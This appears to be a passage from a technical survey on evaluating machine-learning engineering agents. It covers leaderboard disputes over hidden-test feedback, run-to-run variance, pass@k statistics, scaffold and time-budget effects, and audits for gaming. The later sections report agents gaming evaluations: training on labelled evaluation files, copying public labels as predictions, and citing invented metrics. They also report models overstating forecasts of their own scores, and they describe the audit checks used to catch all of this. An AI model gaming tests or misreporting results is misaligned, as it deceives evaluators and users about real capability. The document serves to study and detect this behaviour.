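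The system ran three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions and was scored by the percentage of human entrants it outranked. With the fixed, hidden splits, the average rose from 71.8% after 24 hours to 76.0% after 72. Without them, it was 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. The version with the splits did better even though it had less training data.

Test performance kept rising as the search went on, even when the final submission was chosen on the same 10% of the data that guided the search. Choosing on the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. Overfitting to the search data should have made the choice steadily worse, so these results are good evidence that inconsistent evaluation caused most of the earlier decline. The experiment changed the splits, the access to labels and the scoring program together, so the contribution of each remains unknown. Choosing the final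 submission by its test score would still have added about 4 percentile points after 24 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could become a problem when agents have more computing power.

### Development scores and forecasts in OWE-Bench

The 18-point difference in OWE-Bench between development and hidden scores is much larger than the selection bias in the examples above, because it also includes failures on situations the agent never tested. On five tasks where both sets of cases came from the same source, the development score was at most 3.1 points too high. On another such task, writing a shorter script to reproduce a series of database changes, the development score was 54 points too high. Claude Opus 5.5 had stress-tested its solution only on patterns its rules already handled.

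The average gap is about 12 points when the two tasks that require a solution to work on new machines or in new regions are excluded. Harder hidden cases can also produce a gap even if an agent has not overfitted.

A development score that is far too high can still be useful for choosing. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times, and Cole and colleagues compared three ways of picking one of the eight. The scores below are averages over 21 tasks, on the scale from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling:

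| Field | Random attempt | Best development score | Best hidden score | Share of possible gain kept | Development minus hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 26.2 | 36.6 | 40.7 | 71% | 13.0 |
| Machine learning | 30.1 | 36.9 | 39.7 | 71% | 15.2 |
| Scientific computing | 13.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 48% | 22.4 |
| Software engineering | 27.6 | 32.5 | 42.3 | 34% | 20.1 |
| All tasks | 25.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 52% | 17.6 |

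Choosing the final submission by development score raises the average hidden score by 6.4 points, about half the gain from choosing by hidden score. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the best hidden score is partly due to luck. The share is lowest in software engineering, partly because 134 of 896 attempts there passed every development check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. Across tasks, the more the development scores overstated performance, the less they helped with the choice.

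Within a single run, agents chose their final submissions well. An agent could submit several versions, but only the last one counted. On average, the last version's hidden score was less than 2 points below that of the best version the agent had submitted.

Agents were much worse at predicting how good their work was. After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the same model the task instructions and the run's log, and asked it to forecast the hidden score. The forecasts were 21 points too high on average (95% interval 18 to 25), and all fourteen models overestimated it. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time, but did so in only 55% of runs. In another 44%, the score was below the range.

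The models forecast hidden scores only 5.5 points lower than development scores. The estimates agents made during their runs were also too high, by 25 points. In about half of the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that the solution would not work on new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated.

Telling agents to check their work more carefully did not help. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished solutions to two tasks and had new runs of the same model spend one more hour improving each solution, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to test every change and keep the original unless a change proved better. Agents given the second instruction kept the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the neutral instruction, but the average hidden scores were almost the same. The agents were checking their changes against the same limited cases that had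 misled them before, and in 80 of the 92 runs that made the solution worse, the development score had stayed level or risen.

The choice of cases can also affect how models rank. For most models, the development score was 10 to 22 points above the hidden one, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both. For Gemini 4 Argon, the difference was 35 points. In one task, its best attempt reconstructed both example parts perfectly from their drawings but scored only 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two similar hidden parts. Argon ranked eighth of fourteen on the hidden cases but would have ranked fifth on the visible ones.

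More attempts also use time that an agent could spend on one longer run. On five tasks, Cole and colleagues gave two models either one run with the full time limit or two runs with half the limit each. A half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full one, and choosing whichever of the two half-length runs had the higher development score recovered only 4.0 of those points.

### Limiting what each query reveals

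An evaluator that returns scores on hidden data during the run helps the agent choose its final submission, but the agent can also use repeated queries to learn the labels. Suppose the labels are "yes" or "no" and a leaderboard shows the exact accuracy on 1,000 cases. The agent can submit any set of answers and then change one answer at a time. Each change raises the score by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and lowers it by the same amount if the old one was. After about 1,000 more submissions, the agent knows every label without having trained a model.

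In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder to limit how much contestants learn from each submission. It shows the best score so far, rounded, and changes it only when a new submission beats it. If scores are rounded to the nearest half point, changing one answer in 1,000 will usually have no visible effect.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried a variant in which research agents built with Claude Opus received no score, only a yes or no to whether the new model beat the best one so far. An agent could make up to 50 queries, and the search ended after seven improvements.

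With these limits, it is possible to calculate how far the best model's validation score could be from its true performance. The validation data can influence the agent's work only through the sequence of yes and no answers. The first model always counts as an improvement. The other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 queries, which allows about 14 million sequences. The agent could therefore end up with at most 14 million different models, and the calculation has to cover all of them at once. For *N* possible sequences and *n* validation cases, the margin is

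√(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*n*)),

where *δ* is the accepted probability that the true value lies outside the margin. The formula applies to accuracy and to other averages of scores between 0 and 1.

Bertran and colleagues divided a total *δ* of 5% evenly among the seven improvements. With 5,000 validation cases, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. The number of possible models grows 14-million-fold between the two, but the margin only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of that number. The size of the validation set has a much stronger effect. With only 64 cases, as in the test for MLE-bench's bird-call task, the same formula gives a margin of 42 points, which is far too wide to be useful.

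This variant needs the cap on improvements. Without it, a contestant could still change one answer at a time, because every corrected answer would count as an improvement. The cap limits this method to six corrected cases.

The agents did not seem to need exact scores. Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, those with yes-or-no feedback did as well as those with exact scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, their validation scores were within 1.9 points of their scores on a separate test set. But agents with exact scores showed no overfitting either, even in searches of up to several hundred steps. For agents trying to build a good model, the main benefit of the Ladder is therefore the guarantee.

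The results were very different when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs. Some agents trained on those examples. The validation score reached a new best at 102 points, and at 38 of them it was more than 10% better than the score on separate data.

Bertran and colleagues detected this by giving a second agent the training data and a summary of the first agent's method in at most 128 tokens. The second agent had no validation data, so it could reproduce a good method but not the benefit of training on the validation examples. Its score was clearly lower than the first agent's validation score in all 38 overfitted cases and in 6 of the other 64.

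### The dispute over MLE-bench's leaderboard

The standard MLE-bench setup gives agents no scores. However, developers run the benchmark on their own machines, and the software includes a command that grades any submission file, so a developer can connect this grader to the agent's search. In early 2026, this led to a dispute about which results belonged on the leaderboard.

The dispute began when hundredwz (2026), in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, asked to add results from LoongFlow, an agent from a team at Baidu, and linked to its full code. A commenter who had read the code objected that LoongFlow graded each candidate against the hidden test answers and used the score to decide which candidates to develop further. The commenter argued that results obtained this way measure how efficiently an agent can search with the answers available, and asked for a separate leaderboard.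 Another commenter pointed out that nobody could check for the same practice in the many entries without public code.

A maintainer replied that the leaderboard did not require source code or full details of the method, though one column showed whether the code was available. The maintainers accepted LoongFlow's results on 20 February. OpenAI's repository page from that month still has a single table, in which LoongFlow and the leading agent, Disarray, are marked with the leakage flag.

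Disarray's developers had also reported using feedback from the test set. That feedback may account for much of the 16-point lead that the known leaks in the task files cannot explain. The agent also combined several language models, and its code is not public, so outsiders cannot measure how much the feedback contributed.

The maintainers then moved both agents to a second table. A GitHub user objected, after reading the public code and reports for every entry, that at least two agents still in the main table had also used the hidden test. The user compared four agents:

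| Agent | Medal rate | Use of the hidden test, according to the user | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.8% | feedback reported by the developers, details unknown | second |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 (FM-Agent) | 64.4% | test score and medal guide the search | main |
| LoongFlow | 62.7% | test score guides the search and can end it | second |
| Leeroo (KAPSO) | 50.7% | search ends at the first medal | main |

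In the code that the user found for FM-Agent, the evaluator converts the test score to a number between 0 and 1, then adds 1 for a bronze medal, 2 for a silver or 3 for a gold, so any candidate with a medal ranks above every candidate without one. Famou-Agent 2.0 was first in the main table at the time.

The user argued that the maintainers had penalised teams for being open and treated the others as compliant by default. Of the 28 entries in the main table, 15 had complete public code, 8 had partial code, and 5 had neither code nor a technical report. The user proposed returning to one table, with columns for test-set feedback and for other differences such as hardware and outside knowledge.

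These findings come from one person's reading of public code. The evidence is solid for Leeroo but weaker for the other agent, because Leeroo's developers state in their own paper that a run stops early if the grading software awards any medal.

The Famou-Agent team, however, had said in the discussion of its entry that the agent received feedback only from a separate validation set. According to the user, the repository's history contained no code for scoring on such a set, and the team emptied the repository in mid-March without publishing any. This is a reason to treat the entry as unverified, but it does not prove the team's account false, because the code behind the leaderboard results may have differed from the published example.

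The user's point about incentives is convincing. Both the leakage flag and the move to the second table depended on what teams had disclosed, so a team that used the hidden test and said nothing kept its place. The proposed columns would have the same weakness, since a team could leave them incomplete. A single table would also make it easy to overlook that some agents had an advantage no Kaggle contestant has. It would be more reliable for the organisers to keep the test labels themselves and grade each final submission once.

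If any of the leading entries used feedback from test scores, it could easily have decided their order. Famou-Agent 2.0 was 1.8 points ahead of MARS+, the highest-ranked agent whose published report described no use of test scores. In the experiments by Toledo and colleagues, using test scores only to choose the final submission raised results by 9 to 13 points, though with weaker agents and on the Lite tasks.

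The second table was still up in June 2026, when the team behind another agent, Orze, described Disarray as disqualified for test-set feedback. The leaderboard has since closed to new submissions.

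## Comparing agents across repeated runs and different budgets

The 1.8-point gap between Famou-Agent 2.0 and MARS+ on MLE-bench's leaderboard would be hard to interpret even if every team had kept the test scores away from its agent. The gap amounts to between one and two of the 75 tasks. An agent can win a medal in one run and miss it in the next, every agent does much better on some tasks than on others, and the two teams used different hardware. An evaluator has to work out how much of a gap these differences could produce before crediting it to the agents.

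### How much identical runs differ

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so two runs that start from the same instructions soon diverge. An early decision, such as which type of model to train, can affect the rest of the run.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured the size of this effect on one task. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight fields such as the airline and the departure time. It edits the training code, and an external evaluator scores the resulting model on a million flights the agent never sees. The metric is AUROC, on which guessing scores 50.

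The researchers combined three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times under fixed settings. The starting program scores 71.5. The researchers excluded ten runs that broke the task's data rules. In the remaining runs, the six agents' average scores ranged from 73.6 to 74.6, a difference of 0.95 points. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent was larger, at 1.07 points.

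Three runs per agent, the minimum that MLE-bench's maintainers recommend, are too few to rank these agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took pairs of agents that used the same model and compared their averages over every possible set of three runs. The weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the comparisons, depending on the pair.

The number of runs that each agent needs is roughly

16 × *s*² / *d*²,

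where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the true difference between the agents. With that many runs, a standard significance test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the full range of 0.95 points takes about 20 runs of each agent. The widest gap between two agents with the same model was 0.53 points, which takes about 65. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

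Larger effects are easier to detect, but single runs can still mislead. When the researchers replaced one of the models with a larger one from the same family, the average score rose by 0.91 points, more than seven times the standard error. With only one run of each version, the smaller model would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

These figures come from one task, and the variation will differ on others. Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues tested six coding agents on 500 software repairs, ten times at each of two randomness settings. An agent's success rate over all 500 tasks still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run.

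### Mean success, pass@k and best-of-k

There are several ways to summarise repeated runs. The mean success rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If an agent has made *n* runs at a task and *c* of them succeeded, Chan and colleagues estimate pass@k as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

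Suppose an agent succeeds in two of eight runs. Those eight runs form 70 possible sets of four, and 15 of those sets contain only failures. Pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70, or 79%, although a single run succeeds only 25% of the time. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 68%, and its estimates are too low on average.

The 79% estimate is very uncertain. With two successes in eight runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate is 3% to 65%, which corresponds to a pass@4 between 12% and 99%.

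Evaluators calculate pass@k for each task and average the results across the benchmark. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of single attempts and 34.1% of the time with eight attempts. If it had the same 16.9% chance on every task, eight attempts would have produced a medal 77% of the time. The actual figure is much lower because its medals were concentrated on certain tasks, and on many others it had little chance however often it tried.

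Comparing one agent's pass@k with another's single-run rate can hide a large difference. GPT-4o with AIDE had a pass@6 of 17.0%, almost the same as o1-preview's result with one attempt. With one attempt each, o1-preview won about twice as many medals as GPT-4o.

Best-of-k applies the same idea to scores that vary continuously. It is the average highest score among *k* runs. Suppose four runs of an agent score 20, 30, 40 and 70. The mean is 40, the best of two runs averages 53, and the best of four is 70. An agent that scores 45 every time has a higher mean but a lower best-of-two and best-of-four, because best-of-k favors agents whose scores vary more.

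In OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra has a higher mean score than Claude Opus 5.5 (44.2% against 41.6%), but Opus has a slightly higher best-of-eight score (58.4% against 58.3%). For the seven strongest models, the best-of-eight score was between 13.7 and 18.3 points above the mean. Cole and colleagues used the hidden scores to choose the best of the eight, which an agent cannot do for itself.

The right measure depends on what the user can check. Pass@k suits someone who can recognise a success, for example because a formal proof checker accepts it. The mean suits someone who will run the agent once. A user who must rely on every result unchecked needs the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). For the agent with two successes in eight, this chance is 1/28, or about 4%, for two runs.

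Repeated attempts can be worthwhile even when there are far too few to rank agents. On the flight-delay task, the median hidden score rose from 74.1 to 74.9 when the best of three rule-abiding results was kept, using only data available to the agents to choose it. With ten attempts, the median reached 75.5.

### Error bars for the same tasks and for new ones

Each score on MLE-bench's leaderboard has a standard error, which developers calculate from repeated passes over the same 75 tasks. MLEvolve, for example, scores 61.3% with a standard error of 1.3 points, and many other entries have errors below 1. These errors measure how much a score would vary if developers reran the agent on the same tasks, but not how much it would vary with a different set of 75 similar tasks.

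For an agent with a medal rate of 60%, choosing 75 tasks at random gives a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 75),

or about 5.7 percentage points. A 95% interval for its performance on similar competitions would run from about 49% to 71%, which covers most of the leading entries.

The calculation assumes that the agent always wins a medal on some tasks and never on the rest. If it had a 60% chance on every task, three runs per task would reduce the error to 3.3 points. But then the passes would also vary enough to make the leaderboard's errors about 3.3. Those errors are usually near 1, so the agents must be fairly consistent on each task, and 5.7 is close to the right figure.

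The reported error can be misleading. An entry called Operand ensemble won medals on 14 of the 22 Lite tasks in every pass, so the leaderboard lists its Lite score as 63.64% with an error of 0.00. For a new set of 22 similar tasks, the standard error would be about 10 points.

Only more tasks, not extra repeats, would reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with AIDE 36 times on every task and reported a medal rate of 8.7% with an error of 0.5 points, but the choice of tasks could still contribute an error of up to 3.3 points.

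Cole and colleagues calculated OWE-Bench's intervals across tasks, which makes them much wider. The 95% interval is 46.2% to 63.0% for Claude Fable 5.2's score of 54.6%, and 36.5% to 51.9% for GPT-6 Astra's 44.2%. When they also allowed for variation between runs, the intervals changed by at most 0.3 points, because scores differ far more between tasks than between attempts at the same task.

Although those two intervals overlap, the results still show a difference between the models. Both attempted the same 26 tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The evaluator can therefore take the difference on each task and calculate an interval for the average difference. Fable 5.2's lead is 10.4 points, with an interval of 3.7 to 17.1. Treating the two averages as unrelated would give an interval of roughly −1 to 22, which includes zero. By contrast, Astra, Opus 5.5 and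 GPT-6.1 Sol are all within 3.0 points of one another, and their order could easily change on new tasks.

The MLE-bench leaderboard gives only totals, but its entries come with grading reports for each competition, so anyone could make the same paired comparison.

An interval across tasks still applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark and data like those in its hidden tests, no matter how many times each agent is run. In the flight-delay study, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the hidden test used flights from the same year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then scored the same programs on a million flights from 2007. The programs kept about a third of their gain over the starting code, and the range of the six agents' averages fell from 0.95 points to 0.21.

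### The same model in different scaffolds

In the 2024 experiments on MLE-bench, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of runs with AIDE and 0.8% with MLAB, with OpenHands in between. All three scaffolds produced valid submissions in 44% to 55% of runs, so most of the difference came from the quality of the solutions. MLAB often let the model stop early, and it tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

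A scaffold can even reverse the order of two models. Moukpe and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on DeltaML-Bench with a general scaffold called Modular and with their own search-based scaffold, ARG. The table shows the share of runs that improved on the published baseline:

| Scaffold and time limit | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, 6 hours | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| ARG, 6 hours | 30.2% | 33.9% |
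| Modular, 12 hours | 22.9% | 15.6% |
| ARG, 12 hours | 19.8% | 49.0% |

Claude leads with the Modular scaffold and GPT-5 leads with ARG. Claude's lead is less certain, because the audit flagged at least a third of its Modular runs for gaming. Still, GPT-5's success rate more than tripled with a change of scaffold, and an evaluator's conclusion about the models after testing only one scaffold would have depended on which one they chose.

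The flight-delay study found a similar pattern with newer models. Switching to the larger model raised the average score by 1.52 points in the pi scaffold, but by only 0.67 in Hermes and 0.55 in OpenCode. The researchers noticed this pattern after collecting the data, and it became too weak to confirm on the 2007 flights, so it needs a new test. Even if the pattern doesn't hold, a report should name both the model and the scaffold, because each result describes that particular combination.

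### How the time limit changes the ranking

Cole and colleagues ran six models on all 26 OWE-Bench tasks, doubling the time limit at each step from 1/128 of the full limit up to the full limit. The full limits are 4 to 18 hours, so the shortest runs lasted about two to eight minutes.

GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full limit. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit. Each doubling of the time limit added about 5 points for the GPT models throughout the range. For the Claude models, it added about 2 points at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained only about 11 points over the whole range.

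An evaluator that gave the agents an eighth of the time would therefore have ranked Astra above Fable 5.2, correctly for short runs. Neither ranking shows which agent would score higher with several days per task, when the order could reverse again.

Part of the difference comes from how much of the allotted time the models use. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol work almost until the limit. Fable 5.2 stops after 82% to 88% of any given limit, and Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%.

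The stated time limit can affect scores even if no run reaches it. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs on the aircraft task and 40 of the 48 on storm surges finished within four hours. With the shorter limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked on the aircraft task for the same time and scored the same whether the stated limit was eight hours or sixteen.

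To estimate how an agent would have done with less time, evaluators often run it once with a long limit and save its best solution every hour. Chan and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with AIDE over 100 hours. The method is reasonable for a scaffold that simply repeats the same search step. But if an agent plans around its deadline, its solution four hours into an eight-hour run may be quite different from what it would submit under a four-hour limit.

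### Several short runs or one long run

The DeltaML-Bench table has two results for GPT-5 with ARG, both with 24 hours of scheduled time per task. With four runs of up to six hours each, the success rate per run was 33.9%. With two runs of up to twelve hours each, it was 49.0%.

If every run had the same independent chance of success, at least one of the four six-hour runs would succeed on 81% of tasks (1 − 0.661⁴), and at least one of the two twelve-hour runs would succeed on 74% (1 − 0.51²). The actual figures were much lower, at 62.5% for the six-hour runs and 56.2% for the twelve-hour runs.

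The calculation fails because the tasks differ in difficulty. Runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as the results for the 48 tasks show:

| Runs that succeeded | Tasks expected with equal, independent chances | Actual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 six-hour runs | 9 | 18 |
| 1 of 4 | 19 | 12 |
| 2 of 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 of 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 of 2 twelve-hour runs | 12 | 21 |
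| 1 of 2 | 24 | 7 |
| 2 of 2 | 12 | 20 |

Moukpe and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between depth and breadth. Individual long runs were more reliable, but the larger number of short runs succeeded on more of the tasks. They caution that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of longer runs, because the number of attempts also changed.

The per-task results allow a fairer comparison using equal numbers of runs. Two of the four six-hour runs, chosen at random, would have included a success on 47% of tasks, compared with 56% for the two twelve-hour runs. The advantage of four short runs over two long ones may also be due to chance. Only short runs succeeded on six tasks and only long runs on three, and nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

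It's also unclear whether the extra hours caused the improvement, because the agent didn't use most of them. GPT-5 with ARG worked for an average of 2.4 hours under the six-hour limit and 3.4 hours under the twelve-hour one. On 22 of the tasks, the average run took less than an hour in both settings, but the success rate rose from 38% to 55%, which more working time can hardly explain. The rise may be due to chance, since there were only two long runs per task, or the longer limit may have changed how the agent worked, as it did for Opus in OWE-Bench. With Claude Sonnet 4, ARG stopped after an average of 0.8 hours under the longer limit, about half as long as under the shorter one, and its success rate fell.

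RE-Bench has a similar problem with its human scores. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that how agents compare with human experts depends on the time available. But the 32-hour human score is the best result from four separate eight-hour attempts.

An expert who spent four days on one problem could build on each day's work, which the best-of-four score doesn't capture. Some evidence from agents suggests that this matters. On five OWE-Bench tasks, a single full-length run scored 3.4 points higher than the better of two half-length runs, even when the better one was picked using the hidden scores. The same might not be true of people, and four experts also bring four different ideas to a problem.

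The agents' time can also be split into separate attempts. According to Cole and colleagues, some agents in RE-Bench did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts. An agent with 32 hours could make 64 half-hour attempts, so its best of 64 would be compared with the humans' best of four. This is a fair comparison of what each can achieve in 32 hours if someone can score every attempt, but it doesn't show that the agent's typical attempt is as good as an expert's.

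### Hardware, tokens and cost

Teams may depart from MLE-bench's standard setup if they report it. Leaderboard entries ran for 12 to 36 hours, on hardware ranging from a single 2017-era V100 GPU to two much faster H100s.

PiEvolve's score rose with more time, from medals on 52.0% of tasks in 12 hours to 61.3% in 24. That 9.3-point difference is five times the gap between Famou-Agent 2.0 and MARS+. MLEvolve also scored 61.3%, but in 12 hours and on a newer GPU than PiEvolve's. The leaderboard shows the two as tied, but we can't tell from these results which would score higher under the same conditions.

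More hardware helps only if an agent uses it. In 2024, GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 9.1% of runs without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second. This may not apply to current agents, which can run several training jobs at once.

Evaluators can also compare agents at equal token counts or equal cost, but the two comparisons may favor different agents. In OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt and cost $105, while GPT-6 Astra used 89 million tokens and cost $235. At equal token counts, Astra scored highest at every count its runs reached. At equal cost, GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest from about $0.33 to about $50 per attempt.

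Costs can also depend on details unrelated to the agent's quality. In the flight-delay study, a run with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost an average of $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, at list prices. An agent resends its work history to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. The cache covered about 98% of pi's input but at most 11% of Claude Code's. With pi's cache rate, Claude Code would have cost about $0.20. The caching problem did not occur when Claude Code used a newer version of the same model through the same provider, so the 23-fold difference is weak evidence of what either scaffold costs in general.

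### Results on a small subset

A full MLE-bench evaluation is expensive, so developers often test on fewer tasks. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 85.71% on a subset of MLE-bench for its system, which coordinates several general-purpose coding agents. The best earlier AI system scored 71.43% on the same subset. These percentages match six and five successes on seven tasks, so the 14-point lead is a difference of one task.

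Six successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate from 42% to almost 100%. An agent that succeeds on 60% of similar tasks would get at least six out of seven about one time in six. EurekAgent's design also gives its agents official scores while they work, which would inflate the result if those scores came from the hidden test.

The 85.71% is not comparable with the scores of about 60% on the full benchmark, because the mix of tasks has a large effect. MLEvolve won medals on 80% of the low-complexity tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 42% of the high ones. A developer could raise MLEvolve's score by almost 20 points by leaving out the harder tasks. If a full evaluation is too expensive, using a subset that somebody else fixed in advance, such as MLE-bench Lite, at least prevents the developer from choosing tasks after seeing the results.

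### What a fair comparison has to report

Chan and colleagues ask developers to state the model, the scaffold, the hardware, the running time, whether the agent had internet access, and whether its prompts contained any solutions. To compare two agents, a reader also needs:

- the number of runs started on each task, with crashes and missing submissions counted as failures;
- whether the main figure is an average, a pass@k or a best-of-k, and what information decided which run was best;
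- the time limit in the agent's instructions and the time it actually used, along with tokens and cost;
- the result for each task, so that others can calculate the difference between the agents on the same tasks;
- results under at least two budgets, if the claim is meant to hold beyond one of them.

The main result can then fit in one sentence. For two invented agents, it might read, "In three 24-hour runs on each of 75 competitions, using the same GPU, agent A won medals in 61% of runs and agent B in 55%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval across tasks, 1 to 11)."

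## Checking runs for gaming and deciding how to count them

A medal rate of 61% measures an agent's engineering only if the agent won its medals through engineering. In the flight-delay study's main comparison, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the run someone would pick by score alone is the one most likely to have broken a rule.

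### What counts as gaming

An agent games a task when it raises its score by a route that does not do the intended work. Some cases are hard to classify, because an agent can break a rule without spoiling the final score, or spoil the score without breaking a rule:

| What the agent does | Does it break a rule? | Does it spoil the final score? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an invented constant as its measured metric | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator accepts the agent's number |
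| Trains on a labelled evaluation file | Only if the rules reserve the file for measurement | No, if the final score comes from a separate hidden test |
| Uses a leaked field that the rules do not mention | No | Yes, if the hidden test has the same leak |
| Tunes hard on validation data | No | No, although the development score will be too high |

Five of the ten rule-breaking runs in the flight-delay study trained on the labelled evaluation file. They scored between 78.6 and 82.9 on the hidden flights, while the best run that kept to the rules scored 77.0. The file contained 100,000 extra flights from the same year as the hidden test, so the resulting programs may really have been better at predicting those flights. The claim about the programs' performance can stand, but it would be unfair to compare these runs with those of an agent that left the file alone.

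The same kind of shortcut can also produce a worthless artifact. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentPressureBench, a set of 34 tasks based mostly on Kaggle data. The agent's workspace contains a public evaluation file with its labels, and a simulated user keeps demanding a higher score on that file. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 used the public labels directly as its predictions and scored a perfect 1.00 on the public file but 0.00 on the hidden one. The standard instructions did not explicitly forbid using the labels this way.

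An agent can use a leaked field, such as the username in MLE-bench's pizza task, without knowing it is leaked, so the evaluator should repair the task rather than accuse the agent.

A broad definition of gaming can include heavy tuning on validation data, which is ordinary practice. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents three artificial prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that works on a public test file but not on a hidden one. They count as gaming both deliberate shortcuts and ordinary optimisation that fits the public file without solving the real problem.

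One BAITBENCH task shows how much this matters. Each row belongs to an entity, such as a device, and the number to predict is

*y* = (a part that depends on the features) + (a fixed offset for the entity) + noise.

The features account for about 40% of the variation in *y*, the offsets for another 40% and noise for the rest. The entities in the public test also appear in the training data, with four rows each, so an agent can estimate their offsets and explain about 75% of the variation. The hidden test has only new entities, so an agent can explain at most 40% of the variation there. A developer whose model will always be used on the same devices would be right to estimate the offsets. The basic instructions forbid using the test labels but don't cover repeated entities, so many of these runs would not count as gaming under a definition based only on stated rules.

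*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a narrower definition. An action counts as cheating if the agent takes it to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut and it is either outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. AISI does not use the label to imply an intention to deceive.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count failed attempts at gaming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task in which agents often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted these runs, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating. It left out of its count another task, which allowed only a few operations from a software library. Agents often scored highly on that task by using forbidden operations, but METR could not tell whether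 they had ignored the restriction or forgotten it.

A report can avoid much of this confusion by recording separately whether the agent broke a stated rule, whether the shortcut reached the submitted artifact, and whether it raised the score.

### Checking the code and the training

Audits usually begin with static checks, in which a program examines the submitted code without running it. In DeltaML-Bench, the first layer of the audit checks for fixed return values, numbers in the code that match the reported metric, unfinished functions, error handlers that return a preset result, and words such as "dummy" or "fake". According to Moukpe and colleagues, any run with a violation scores zero. These checks need little enough computation to run on every submission, but they can flag legitimate code. For example, statisticians call a column of zeros and ones a dummy variable, so the word is common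 in ordinary programs.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used more specific checks and read the code behind every match. One check traced the evaluation labels through each program to see whether they reached the training step. The other looked for statistics computed from the batch of flights being scored, which the rules also forbade. The researchers cleared seven matches, including four tracing errors and one borderline case. In the borderline case, an agent had trained a classifier to tell evaluation flights from training flights, without using their labels, and used it to weight the training flights. The researchers allowed this and published their reasons.

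The researchers also tried a simple screen that flagged any run whose best evaluation score was more than 3 points above its hidden score. It would have excluded two runs that followed the rules and missed two that had trained on the evaluation labels. The gap between the two scores is a poor test for this violation because training on the evaluation labels can raise both. To detect predictions that depend on the rest of the batch without reading code, they suggest that the evaluator change the other rows and check whether the prediction for the original row changes.

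DeltaML-Bench's second layer checks that training took place. It requires a saved model, a log of training batches, and a fall in the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. The minimums depend on the task and range from 1 to 50 megabytes for the model, 10 to 200 for the number of logged batches, and 0.01 to 0.1 for the fall in loss. The files must be recent, and the logged metric must match the reported one. The audit also compares the logs with templates to catch copied logs.

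These checks make it harder to invent a result, but an agent that can report a false metric can also falsify its logs. The checks could also fail an honest solution that needs little training, such as a better way to combine existing models' predictions.

MLE-bench's tools include the notebook comparison that Chan and colleagues used to check for plagiarism. Solutions with a similarity above 60% warrant a closer look.

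### Reading the full log

A submitted table of predictions looks the same whether a trained model produced it or the agent typed in the answers. MLE-bench therefore also uses a language model to check run logs for rule violations, such as predictions the agent wrote by hand.

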